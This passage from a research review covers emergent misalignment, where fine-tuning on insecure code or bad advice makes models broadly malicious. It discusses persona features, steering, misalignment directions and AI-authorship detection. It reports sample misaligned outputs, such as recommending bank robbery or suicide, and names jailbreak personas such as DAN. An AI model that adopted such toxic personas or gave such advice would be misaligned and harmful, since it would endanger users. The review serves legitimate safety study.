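Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause emergent misalignment, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had openly requested. A third control, a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, did comply but did not become broadly malicious. The insecure-code model, by contrast, usually still refused explicit harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is therefore different from a loss of safety training. Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the intent the assistant seems to have in the training examples.

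The effect also depends on format. In another experiment, the training data were number sequences from a model told to be evil, so they often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model gave the most misaligned answers when questions had the same format as the training data. Similarly, the insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in a Python template. A malicious person would be malicious in any format, so author inference alone doesn't explain this.

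Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside the source code of a web application. In that format, it gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version did. The rates are uncertain because code that makes a web page display "join my cult" can count as both insecure code and a misaligned answer. But the effect does not require post-training.

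### Bad advice in many fields

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, extended the finding to eight kinds of advice: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each field and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one type of answer at a time and tested it on 44 questions from Betley's team. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

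Training on either subtly or obviously wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every field, while training on correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to consider robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect. The scoring may explain some of that difference, because it counts absurd or satirical replies as incoherent, and the models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more of them.

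The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. Before fine-tuning, this model already scored 7% for misalignment because it gave harmful replies in a few narrow areas, such as recommending suicide to vulnerable users. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary model became, so safety training had little influence on the result.

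Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, with an automated grader rewarding its inaccurate answers. In the earlier experiments, a thousand bad answers written by another model could have carried traces of the instructions that model received. This experiment rules out that explanation because o3-mini wrote its own answers and received only numerical rewards. Many of the o3-mini models still became misaligned, especially those without safety training. The researchers conclude that a harmful character is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents one.

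Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering. The original o3-mini's chain of thought often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. The models rewarded for bad advice more often mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy" persona, "AntiGPT" or "DAN" (short for "Do Anything Now", a character from prompts that try to bypass safety rules). This fits unusually well with the idea that training changed which character the model writes as, although a chain of thought may not describe the computation that produces the answer.

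### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues then looked for the internal change behind the behaviour:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model as it processed pre-training documents. Its dictionary has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active at each token.
2. They applied it to the post-trained model on the 44 test questions, before and after harmful fine-tuning, and calculated how much each feature's average activation increased.
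3. They ranked the features by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. Each feature's number is its rank.
4. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000. For the most promising features, they adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.
5. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly and examined the texts that activated them most.

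| Feature | Texts that activate it most |
|---|---|
| 10, "toxic persona" | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| 89, sarcastic advice | Satirical advice to do something reckless or unethical |
| 31, sarcasm and satire | Reports of what someone said sarcastically |
| 55, sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic dialogue |
| 340, "what not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
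| 274, conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many series |
| 401, miscellaneous fiction | Narrative in mixed genres |
| 249, understatement | Stories that play down something important |
| 269, scathing review | Snide reviews of entertainment and other experiences |
| 573, first-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

The autoencoder learned its features from the base model, so the concepts they represent existed before the harmful fine-tuning. But the method can't detect features that fine-tuning creates from scratch, so any explanation it produced had to be in terms of existing ones.

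In ordinary documents, the toxic persona feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen laughing about the mansions they had shelled. In chat logs, it activates on prompts that ask the model to play a character without ethics, such as a career counsellor who recommends deception and crime. Steering GPT-4o with this feature makes the model sound like a comically evil character.

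### Steering, early warning and recovery

Steering towards the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers had selected the ten features for their effect on misalignment, so this result was partly guaranteed. It is more informative that the same features worked in models trained on different subjects, and that different features produced different kinds of harm. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while feature 31, for sarcasm and satire, did produce factual errors.

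The increase in the toxic persona feature also separated every aligned model from every misaligned one in the advice and code experiments. Many of those models had been used to choose the feature, so a fairer test comes from other models, such as a GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on programming tests. This model scored 0% on the 44 questions but was more deceptive than its control in other situations. Its toxic persona feature was more active than the control's, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

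The researchers also varied the proportion of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. The models first gave misaligned answers when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, whereas the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5%. We would expect this if the models infer what kind of author is speaking, since evidence for a malicious speaker can accumulate well before that speaker becomes likely enough to change an answer, but any other internal cause that has to pass a threshold would produce the same pattern.

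Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 answers containing secure code, which reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Such a fast recovery from so little data is what we would expect if harmful fine-tuning only makes one existing character more likely than another. But in a broader set of tests, some kinds of misaligned behaviour remained above their original level after 180 training steps, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

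*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about how quickly the model recovered. The researchers alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky and safe financial advice. At first, it recovered within 40 safe examples and then resisted further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the lengths were made similar. Wang and colleagues used a different model and different data, so their result may hold, but it would be more convincing with answers of matched length.

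### Single features in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, because outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4o (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They fine-tuned each model on harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a copy trained on good advice in the same field. This separates the effects of the harmful advice from those of the subject. The harmful versions gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time.

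Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with morality. Among those that did, features for evading restrictions, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. Vetter and colleagues selected 126 promising features by hand and steered the aligned models with them, again allowing at most 10% incoherent answers. Only 25 caused misalignment.

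| Model | Most effective feature | Misaligned answers when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |

In both Gemma models, steering with one feature caused more misalignment than harmful fine-tuning had. In Llama and Qwen, steering did not reach the highest rates that fine-tuning produced. In three of the models, steering with random features that had also changed during fine-tuning almost never caused coherent misalignment. The best results for these random features averaged at most 0.2%, compared with 2% to 5% for the selected features.

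The features also produced recognisably different outlooks. Given the same prompt, Gemma 2 responded with a fantasy of being worshipped by the whole world when steered with one feature, strict rules about gender when steered with another, and a call for mass mobilisation when steered with a third. A single harmful character can't explain all three responses, though several characters might.

Steering could also reduce misalignment in a fine-tuned model. In Llama, strengthening a feature associated with claims about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers after medical training from 23% to 2%. This makes sense if strengthening the assistant character weakens the harmful ones. But the features that caused the most misalignment were often not the best for suppressing it, so a feature that can produce harmful behaviour is not necessarily the one through which fine-tuning produced it.

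### Villains on the web

Vetter and colleagues next looked for the kinds of documents that might have taught the models these features. They sampled one million web pages from an open pre-training collection, spread evenly over 24 topics, and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. Three themes recurred. Some pages described dark fictional characters, often on fan sites. Others concerned domination, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes. A third group covered various subjects but shared a mocking or cynical tone.

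The four models' training data are not public, so these pages only indicate the kind of text involved. High activation also doesn't prove that a page helped create the feature. The feature could have formed from other documents and also activate on these.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on the pages that most strongly activated three of the features, after another model had cleaned up each page's text and written a suitable question for it. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a Gemma 3 model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini used the same pages only as inspiration for new questions and answers, misalignment reached 10.4% with fewer than 10% incoherent answers. New pairs inspired by random pages reached only 4.0% under the same conditions, so the villainous content accounted for part of the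 misalignment.

Author inference is a natural explanation. Fans usually write the fan pages about villains, and victims often write the first-person accounts of abuse, so producing such pages does not show that an assistant is cruel. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that real vulnerable code barely activated the toxic persona feature, which fits because most programmers introduce security flaws by accident. But the human-written web pages also made the models much less coherent, as did random web pages. The models may simply have failed to learn anything useful from answers that look like web pages.

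*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that harmful characters come from pre-training. The researchers examined versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, saved at different points in its training. Because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, they described a character called Alex who "operates with intent to cause harm" and had the model continue a story about him. They could extract a direction for "evil" within the first 0.22% of pre-training. Adding even these early directions to the final assistant's activations made it more evil, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pre-training. The study does not test whether harmful fine-tuning uses the same direction.

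### Changing what models read about AI

Besides stories about people, another possible source is text about AI. Training data contains a great deal of it, much of it about machines that deceive or attack their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000. For the last two, they supplemented the ordinary text with millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a difficult choice and behaves badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

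Tice and colleagues then told each base model that it was an AI and gave it two sets of questions about scenarios with two possible actions. The synthetic documents covered situations from only the first set.

| Pre-training text | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Little about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
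| Added stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not. The benefit of the good examples persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra stories of bad AI also ended up better than the ordinary model after post-training, which would not be expected if models simply behaved like the AI described in their training data. The researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

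These models learned what sort of character an AI is and then behaved accordingly, which is close to a direct test of the second link. But when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations, every model showed broad emergent misalignment, and none was consistently more resistant.

The filtered model's training data contained little about evil machines, yet fine-tuning on bad advice still made it harmful. The human villains left in the data may have been enough to produce the harmful persona. The result also suggests that a good default character does not remove the bad ones from the model, so fine-tuning can still activate them.

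### Speakers, genres and tones

Wang and colleagues argue that harm spreads because fine-tuning strengthens harmful personas that the language model learned in pre-training, an explanation similar to the persona selection model. However, several of the ten features do not seem to represent people. First-person narrative is a grammatical form, miscellaneous fiction has no typical speaker, and a scathing review is a genre, though the people who write such reviews often sound alike.

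It is also unclear whether the features that look most like characters represent the author. One of the texts that most strongly activates the toxic persona feature is a news report about an award for the year's most sexist remarks. The report's author disapproves of the remarks. Feature 31 is highly active on a football report that describes an assistant coach's answers as sarcastic, although the report itself is not sarcastic. In these cases, the features respond to a person in the text, or simply to what that person says, rather than to the author.

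A better test would vary the speaker and the content separately, for example by having a cruel character give gardening advice and a kind one describe an act of cruelty. The toxic persona feature represents a character if it responds to the gardening advice, and toxic content if it responds to the description of cruelty. The chat logs give some support to the character interpretation, since this feature and the three main sarcasm features respond to instructions to play a toxic or sarcastic character.

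The genre explanation fits one finding well. Training on obviously wrong advice mostly strengthened features for sarcasm and satire, while training on subtly wrong advice strengthened the feature for understatement. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more satirical answers. A web page that tells readers never to see a doctor is often a joke, so the model may have learned to treat the text as satire, or equally to treat the author as a satirist. These explanations are hard to tell apart because genre and author usually go together. In either case, the model learned something broader about the source of the text from examples on one subject.

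### One misalignment direction or several

A simpler account needs no characters. In two studies from 2025, Turner, Soligo and others suggested that one general direction for misalignment may be enough. As Wang and colleagues report, Turner and others produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and in some cases by changing a single weight matrix in the simplest possible way:

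new output = old output + (a · input) × b

Here a and b are lists of numbers learned in fine-tuning. The change depends on one direction of the input and adds one direction to the output. With small changes of this general kind, a 14-billion-parameter model could give misaligned answers 40% of the time and remain 99% coherent.

Soligo and others subtracted the average activations on a fine-tuned model's aligned answers from those on its misaligned answers. Adding the resulting direction to the original model's activations made it misaligned. Ablating the direction made several different misaligned models better behaved, and directions from models trained on different data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. The direction could represent a malicious speaker, which would fit the persona account, or it could represent harmfulness in general rather than any speaker.

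*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the direction is less general. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from bad medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the average for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. The difference was partly due to format. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as computer functions that return the same advice, the resulting direction in a Qwen model had a similarity of only 0.46 with the original. Changing the format of training data in this way also reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

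Two directions can have a low cosine similarity and still share a component. Suppose each direction has three components, representing malicious character, advice and code in that order. If medical training produces the direction (1, 3, 0) and insecure code produces (1, 0, 3), their cosine similarity is only 0.1, even though their malicious character components are equal. This could reconcile the low similarities with Wang and colleagues' finding that the toxic persona feature was active in all their misaligned models.

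The ablation result is stronger evidence against a universal direction for misalignment, though it is a single comparison in one model. After training on medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. If both directions contained a shared malicious character, removing either should have lowered the rate at least slightly.

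### Does the character depend on the question?

Li and colleagues also challenge the persona account itself. They took 822 questions from real chatbot users and measured how far each one was from the harmful training data in the original model's activations:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity of (question, average training prompt)

After fine-tuning, the closer questions received more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

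The correlation of −0.73 makes the relationship look tighter than it is for individual questions, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best results. Open-ended questions, which leave more room for a harmful answer, also tended to be closer to the advice datasets, so open-endedness could explain the relationship for those datasets. Open-endedness does not explain the result for insecure code, where it was not related to distance in this way.

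To compare this pattern with a change of persona, the researchers instructed the original models to be evil. The correlation between harmfulness and distance then averaged −0.08 across four models, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from adopting an evil persona.

The individual results are less clear. With the evil instruction, the correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. In Olmo, the instruction produced almost the same correlation as fine-tuning (−0.66 and −0.65). The comparison may also be a poor test of the persona account, because an instruction to be evil applies to every question, while insecure code only provides evidence about a speaker in a certain kind of situation. Dubiński and colleagues' conditional personas, which return when a question resembles the training data, would produce the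 pattern that Li and colleagues found.

This reply weakens the persona explanation, since a character that appears only near its training data explains less than one that appears everywhere. But a persona still explains why a model trained on bad car advice recommends robbing a bank, when it could have just become unreliable about everything. Distance from the training data doesn't explain this, though it does predict which questions will get harmful answers.

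### Models that deny being misaligned

A model with a consistent character should describe itself in a way that fits its behaviour. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI.

Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, legal advice or security advice always chose the aligned description, although they also gave many harmful answers. When shown one of its own very harmful answers beside an alternative, the model trained on risky financial advice correctly identified its own answer 99% of the time. The insecure-code model did so only 14% of the time, but it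 correctly identified its own harmless answers 97% of the time.

Author inference could explain both groups. Someone who hides flaws in code would probably claim to be trustworthy, while someone who openly recommends reckless investments might not bother. But because this explanation fits either result, the results give it little support. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen harmful traits without changing how the model describes itself. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model, which fits separate traits better than a single character.

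*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different personas apart, rather than making one of them more likely. To test this, the paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to preserve the questionnaire answers it gives under various assigned personas. If the assistant still became harmful while the other personas remained distinct, that would show that the harm does not depend on a collapse.

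### The same words from a reckless speaker

Nadaf's experiment comes closest to separating the speaker from the content. It compares author inference with an accumulation account, in which fine-tuning changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect other behaviour.

Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write answers under a neutral instruction. The model then processed each answer twice, once after a description of a dangerously reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one. The answer's words were identical both times, so any difference in their activations came from the description. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf kept the four main directions in which the activations differed. These sets of directions overlapped by 51% on average between subjects, compared with 0.08% for random sets of the same size. The directions shared across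 subjects overlapped by only 18% with those for writing style.

Removing the reckless-speaker directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. When Nadaf added the reckless-speaker directions to the original model without fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

This is strong evidence that a representation of the speaker can produce broad harm. The evidence that fine-tuning ordinarily causes broad harm through this representation is weaker, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which left it nothing to generalise from. An intervention that left the bad medical advice intact but prevented the broader harm would be more convincing.

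Nadaf also found that spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects caused more broad misalignment than the subjects' individual effects and the greater variety of the data could explain. This result bears more directly on author inference, because a source that gives bad medical advice may just be ignorant of medicine, but one that is wrong in four fields is more likely to be reckless or malicious in general.

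Author inference explains the results on perceived intent less well. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on the insecure code from Betley's team and, separately, on the same code presented as educational. The first training step pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers with the insecure version than with the educational one. After full training, though, models trained on the insecure version gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. Betley and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-4o. Rates this low may be too noisy to show the difference in a model of this size.

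Nadaf extracted the directions from a post-trained model, so they could have formed during pretraining or post-training. Repeating the extraction on the base version of Qwen2.5-14B would show whether the model already represented the reckless speaker before post-training.

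## Tests of whether represented authorship reaches the answer

A model can hold information about an author without using it to answer questions about that author. Measuring this gap requires scoring the model's internal states and its answers against the same known fact. Laubrock (2026) did this in *Represented but misread* for a simple fact, whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

### Three sets of German texts

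The first set contained short chat messages. Students wrote 61 for the study and never published them, so the models could not have memorised those messages. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote another 239 on the same topics, and Laubrock cut every message to 25 words. The second set paired 38 newspaper segments by a local journalist with 65 that GPT-5.4 wrote from the same facts. The third contained 119 pairs of textbook chapter summaries, one from the book and one from ChatGPT.

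Laubrock gave these texts to six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and to their post-trained versions, and asked in German whether a person or an AI had written each one. Laubrock then compared the probabilities of the two possible answers, "KI" (AI) and "Mensch" (human):

score = log P("KI") − log P("Mensch")

The measure of success, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge tells two things apart from any general preference for one answer:

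d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.75) is 0.67. In an invented example, two AI texts score −1 and −3, and two human texts score −2 and −4. All four scores are negative, so the model always answers "human" and is right half the time. But the AI text has the higher score in three of the four AI-human pairs, so the AUC is 0.75 and d′ is 0.95. Swapping the two groups' scores would make d′ −0.95.

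A general bias toward "human" lowers every score equally and leaves d′ unchanged. A negative d′ therefore needs another explanation, such as the model treating typical features of AI texts as signs of a human author.

### Good probes, poor answers

Laubrock trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the prompt and kept all texts derived from the same original together when splitting the data.

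| d′ | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 1.7 | AUC at least 0.99 | AUC at least 0.99 |
| Probes (median) | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Answers, base models (median) | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Answers, post-trained models (median) | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The post-trained model did worse than its base model with the same prompt in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change in d′ was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). Across three wordings of the prompt, the average change was −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with every wording.

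The reversals were sometimes large. Qwen3 8B reached −1.01 on the newspaper segments after post-training, which means that it leaned more towards "AI" for the human texts than for the AI texts. This does not mean that it gave many wrong answers, because in most conditions the models gave nearly every text the same answer.

In the first row of the table, counting words worked at least as well as reading the activations, so by Garg's standard the probes do not show that the models represent an author. The useful words also differed between the sets. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chats in reverse, so these models do not seem to have a single direction for "written by an AI" that works on all text.

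Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives in the chats as signs of an AI, although the students used more long words and adjectives than the AI systems. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and impersonal. Placing 16 labelled examples before each text usually improved the answers, but the post-trained models still did worse than their base models.

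Larger models may have less of this problem. In a pilot study, Claude Opus 4.6 attributed at most 14% of its own chat messages to an AI, but its confidence ratings ranked the messages fairly well (AUC 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt).

Laubrock also tested whether the models used prior probabilities as Bayes' rule requires. Telling a model that 80% of the texts come from an AI, instead of 20%, should add log 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds for every text. The base models' scores rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. In five of the six post-trained models, scores rose by 3.67 to 10.93, and the increase varied between texts. Part of this larger increase occurs because post-trained models give more extreme scores in general.

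### Where post-training changed the judgment

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of post-training. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, most of the decline on the textbook summaries came from the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. Laubrock located the change by combining the copies from before and after this stage.

Model stitching joins the lower layers of one copy of a model to the upper layers of a second copy. Activation patching is used here between the two copies instead of between two texts. Both copies process the same prompt, and the researcher moves the internal states at selected positions from one copy to the other.

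| Apertus on the textbook summaries | d′ |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 |
| First 8 layers base, other 24 fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| First 8 layers fine-tuned, other 24 base | −0.50 |
| Fine-tuned, with base states for the text (layer 16) | −0.11 |
| Fine-tuned, with base states for the question (layer 16) | 0.41 |
| Base, with fine-tuned states for the text (layer 16) | 0.43 |
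| Base, with fine-tuned states for the question (layer 16) | −0.42 |

The stitching results point to the early layers. The patching results show that, halfway through the network, the difference lies at the question that follows the text and no longer at the text. Fine-tuning seems to have changed which information passes from the text to the question. In Apertus's lower layers, though, the states for the text also carried part of the difference, so its representation of the text had also changed to some extent.

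The exact numbers may not be reliable, because some of the combined models' results fell outside the range of the two originals. Joining parts of two networks can itself affect the results, especially when the judgment is already close to chance.

In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report a similar gap but locate it elsewhere. When they asked Qwen3-8B whether it had written a given text, it was right only 39% of the time on average. Its final-layer activations nevertheless separated its own texts from others, and using them to correct its answers raised accuracy to 83%. The researchers attribute the original failure to information lost in the last step, when the model converts its activations into word probabilities. But lost information should leave accuracy near 50%, and it was 33% when the other texts were by ChatGPT. A score that low fits better with the model misreading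 the available information, as in Laubrock's study.

### A judgment that post-training repaired

Post-training can also bring answers closer to what a model represents. Laubrock asked the same models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model. The Apertus base model's answers tended to rank false statements above true ones (a d′ of −0.88), and OLMo 2's answers separated the two only weakly (0.80). After supervised fine-tuning, Apertus reached the highest measurable score, 4.54, and OLMo 2 reached 3.36.

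In both base models, a probe trained on statements without "not" ranked the negated statements in reverse, as if it detected only whether the city and country belonged together. This may explain the earlier failure. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

In Apertus, the repair appeared mainly at the words after the statement. In OLMo 2, however, copying the fine-tuned model's layer 12 states for the statement alone into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement.

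Laubrock searched both models' fine-tuning data for an explanation. OLMo 2's data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but the search found no requests in either model's data to judge whether an AI had written a text. This suggests that fine-tuning helps when it includes examples of the judgment, but two datasets are not enough to establish that.

### Two thousand labelled examples

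Laubrock therefore changed the training data. Each version of the OLMo 2 base model received the same 20,000 ordinary conversations, and some also received 1,994 judgments about who wrote a German news article. These judgments were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that formal articles come from an AI.

| d′ of the answers | Similar news articles | Newspaper | Textbook | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
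| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Stereotyped labels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on three kinds of text but made them worse on the chats, where the cues learned from news lead to wrong answers. Probes trained on the activations still separated the chats about as well as before.

To check this explanation, Laubrock trained a probe on news articles in the original base model and applied it to the chats. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. The first correlation was still 0.63 after Laubrock controlled for a classifier that used only word frequencies. So fine-tuning had connected the answer to something beyond word frequencies that the base model already represented.

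This shows that a small amount of training can determine how a model uses information about an author. It does not explain why ordinary post-training made the answers worse, because the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce that decline.

### Separating an author from vocabulary and topic

The strong word-frequency results raise the question of how much a property such as authorship adds to a model's activations beyond the words themselves. Shen and colleagues address this kind of question with an encoding probe, which works in reverse and predicts the activations from a list of properties. The researcher then removes one property and measures how much worse the prediction becomes:

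contribution = variance unexplained without the property − variance unexplained with all properties

They tested the method on models that process recorded speech. In one of these, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. Yet the speaker's identity contributed little to the activations, and removing it from the encoding probe hurt the prediction less than removing the speech sounds did.

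The same method could test Tam's party signal. Suppose topic, vocabulary and party together leave 60% of the variance in the activations unexplained. If leaving out topic raises the unexplained share to 75%, but leaving out party raises it only to 61%, then party explains little that topic and vocabulary do not. The result would depend on how fully the researcher had described each property. As with an ordinary probe, it would not show whether the model uses party.

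In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained to match passages by the same author use the information about style available in their activations. The models started from the same network and differed mainly in how they compared two passages. One averaged the token activations in each passage before comparing them, while another compared individual tokens. Linear probes could read features of style, such as word length and punctuation, equally well from both models at every layer. But the averaging model placed 12% of the matching passages among its top 20 results, compared with 49% for the model that compared individual tokens.

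The researchers then replaced the activations for a passage by different authors with those for a matching passage, one layer at a time. The correct ranking usually returned from layer 10 in the averaging model and from layer 16 in the token-by-token model. It is unclear what this difference means, because the swap, as they describe it, replaces all of a passage's activations at that layer. The later computation should then be almost the same as for the matching passage, whichever layer is swapped. The probe result does not depend on the swap, and it shows that style can be equally easy to decode even when performance is very different.

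### Explicit judgments and ordinary writing

Laubrock's result may explain why Tam's model named the right party for only 64.4% of tweets even though a probe did much better. The model may represent the party but still give the wrong answer when asked. Computing d′ from how strongly it favors "Republican" over "Democrat" would show whether it ranks the tweets better than its answers suggest.

But the quality of a model's answer to this question doesn't directly test author inference. A model can continue a conservative columnist's article in a conservative voice without being able to name the columnist's politics. Laubrock asked the models to judge texts, not continue them.

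G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, used a test closer to ordinary continuation. They measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. They gave each of five post-trained models its own replies to 20 prompts and the other four models' replies to the same prompts. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own replies. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same entropy on the post-trained version's replies as on the other models' replies.

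The post-trained Llama also had lower entropy when reading text it had written in one persona if it was instructed to play that persona rather than another. This is evidence that a model's ordinary predictions depend partly on whether the character it is playing matches the writer of the text. The effect need not involve recognising an author, though, because a model's own text naturally contains words that it finds likely. G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal representation of how surprising the latest token was.

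When the researchers asked Llama whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer, it relied on a different mechanism. They could reverse its verdict by changing stored information about the user's request, but the part of that change along the directions for surprise and entropy had no effect. A model's explicit report about who wrote a text can therefore be a poor guide to how authorship affects its writing.

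Something similar can happen with users. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated users who mentioned foods, hobbies and other interests stereotypically linked to a group but didn't say they belonged to it. When asked directly about the user's race, age, gender or social class, three models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But a probe on Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time after conversations with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. When a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

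Here the model's writing seems to reflect an inference that did not appear in its direct answers. Association could also explain the result, because a conversation about miso soup makes Korean food more likely to come up whoever the user is. The model may also infer less by itself than the probe suggests, since the researchers inserted a phrase such as "I think the race of this user is" before recording the activations.

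### Blocking the signal

The most direct test is to remove the representation of the author and see whether the writing changes. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried something similar by steering models towards a "no information" state. The steering generally failed, and the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when answering questions that did not ask about it directly. Adding a "no information" direction may leave the representation of the inferred group in place, so this failure does not show that the inference was irrelevant.

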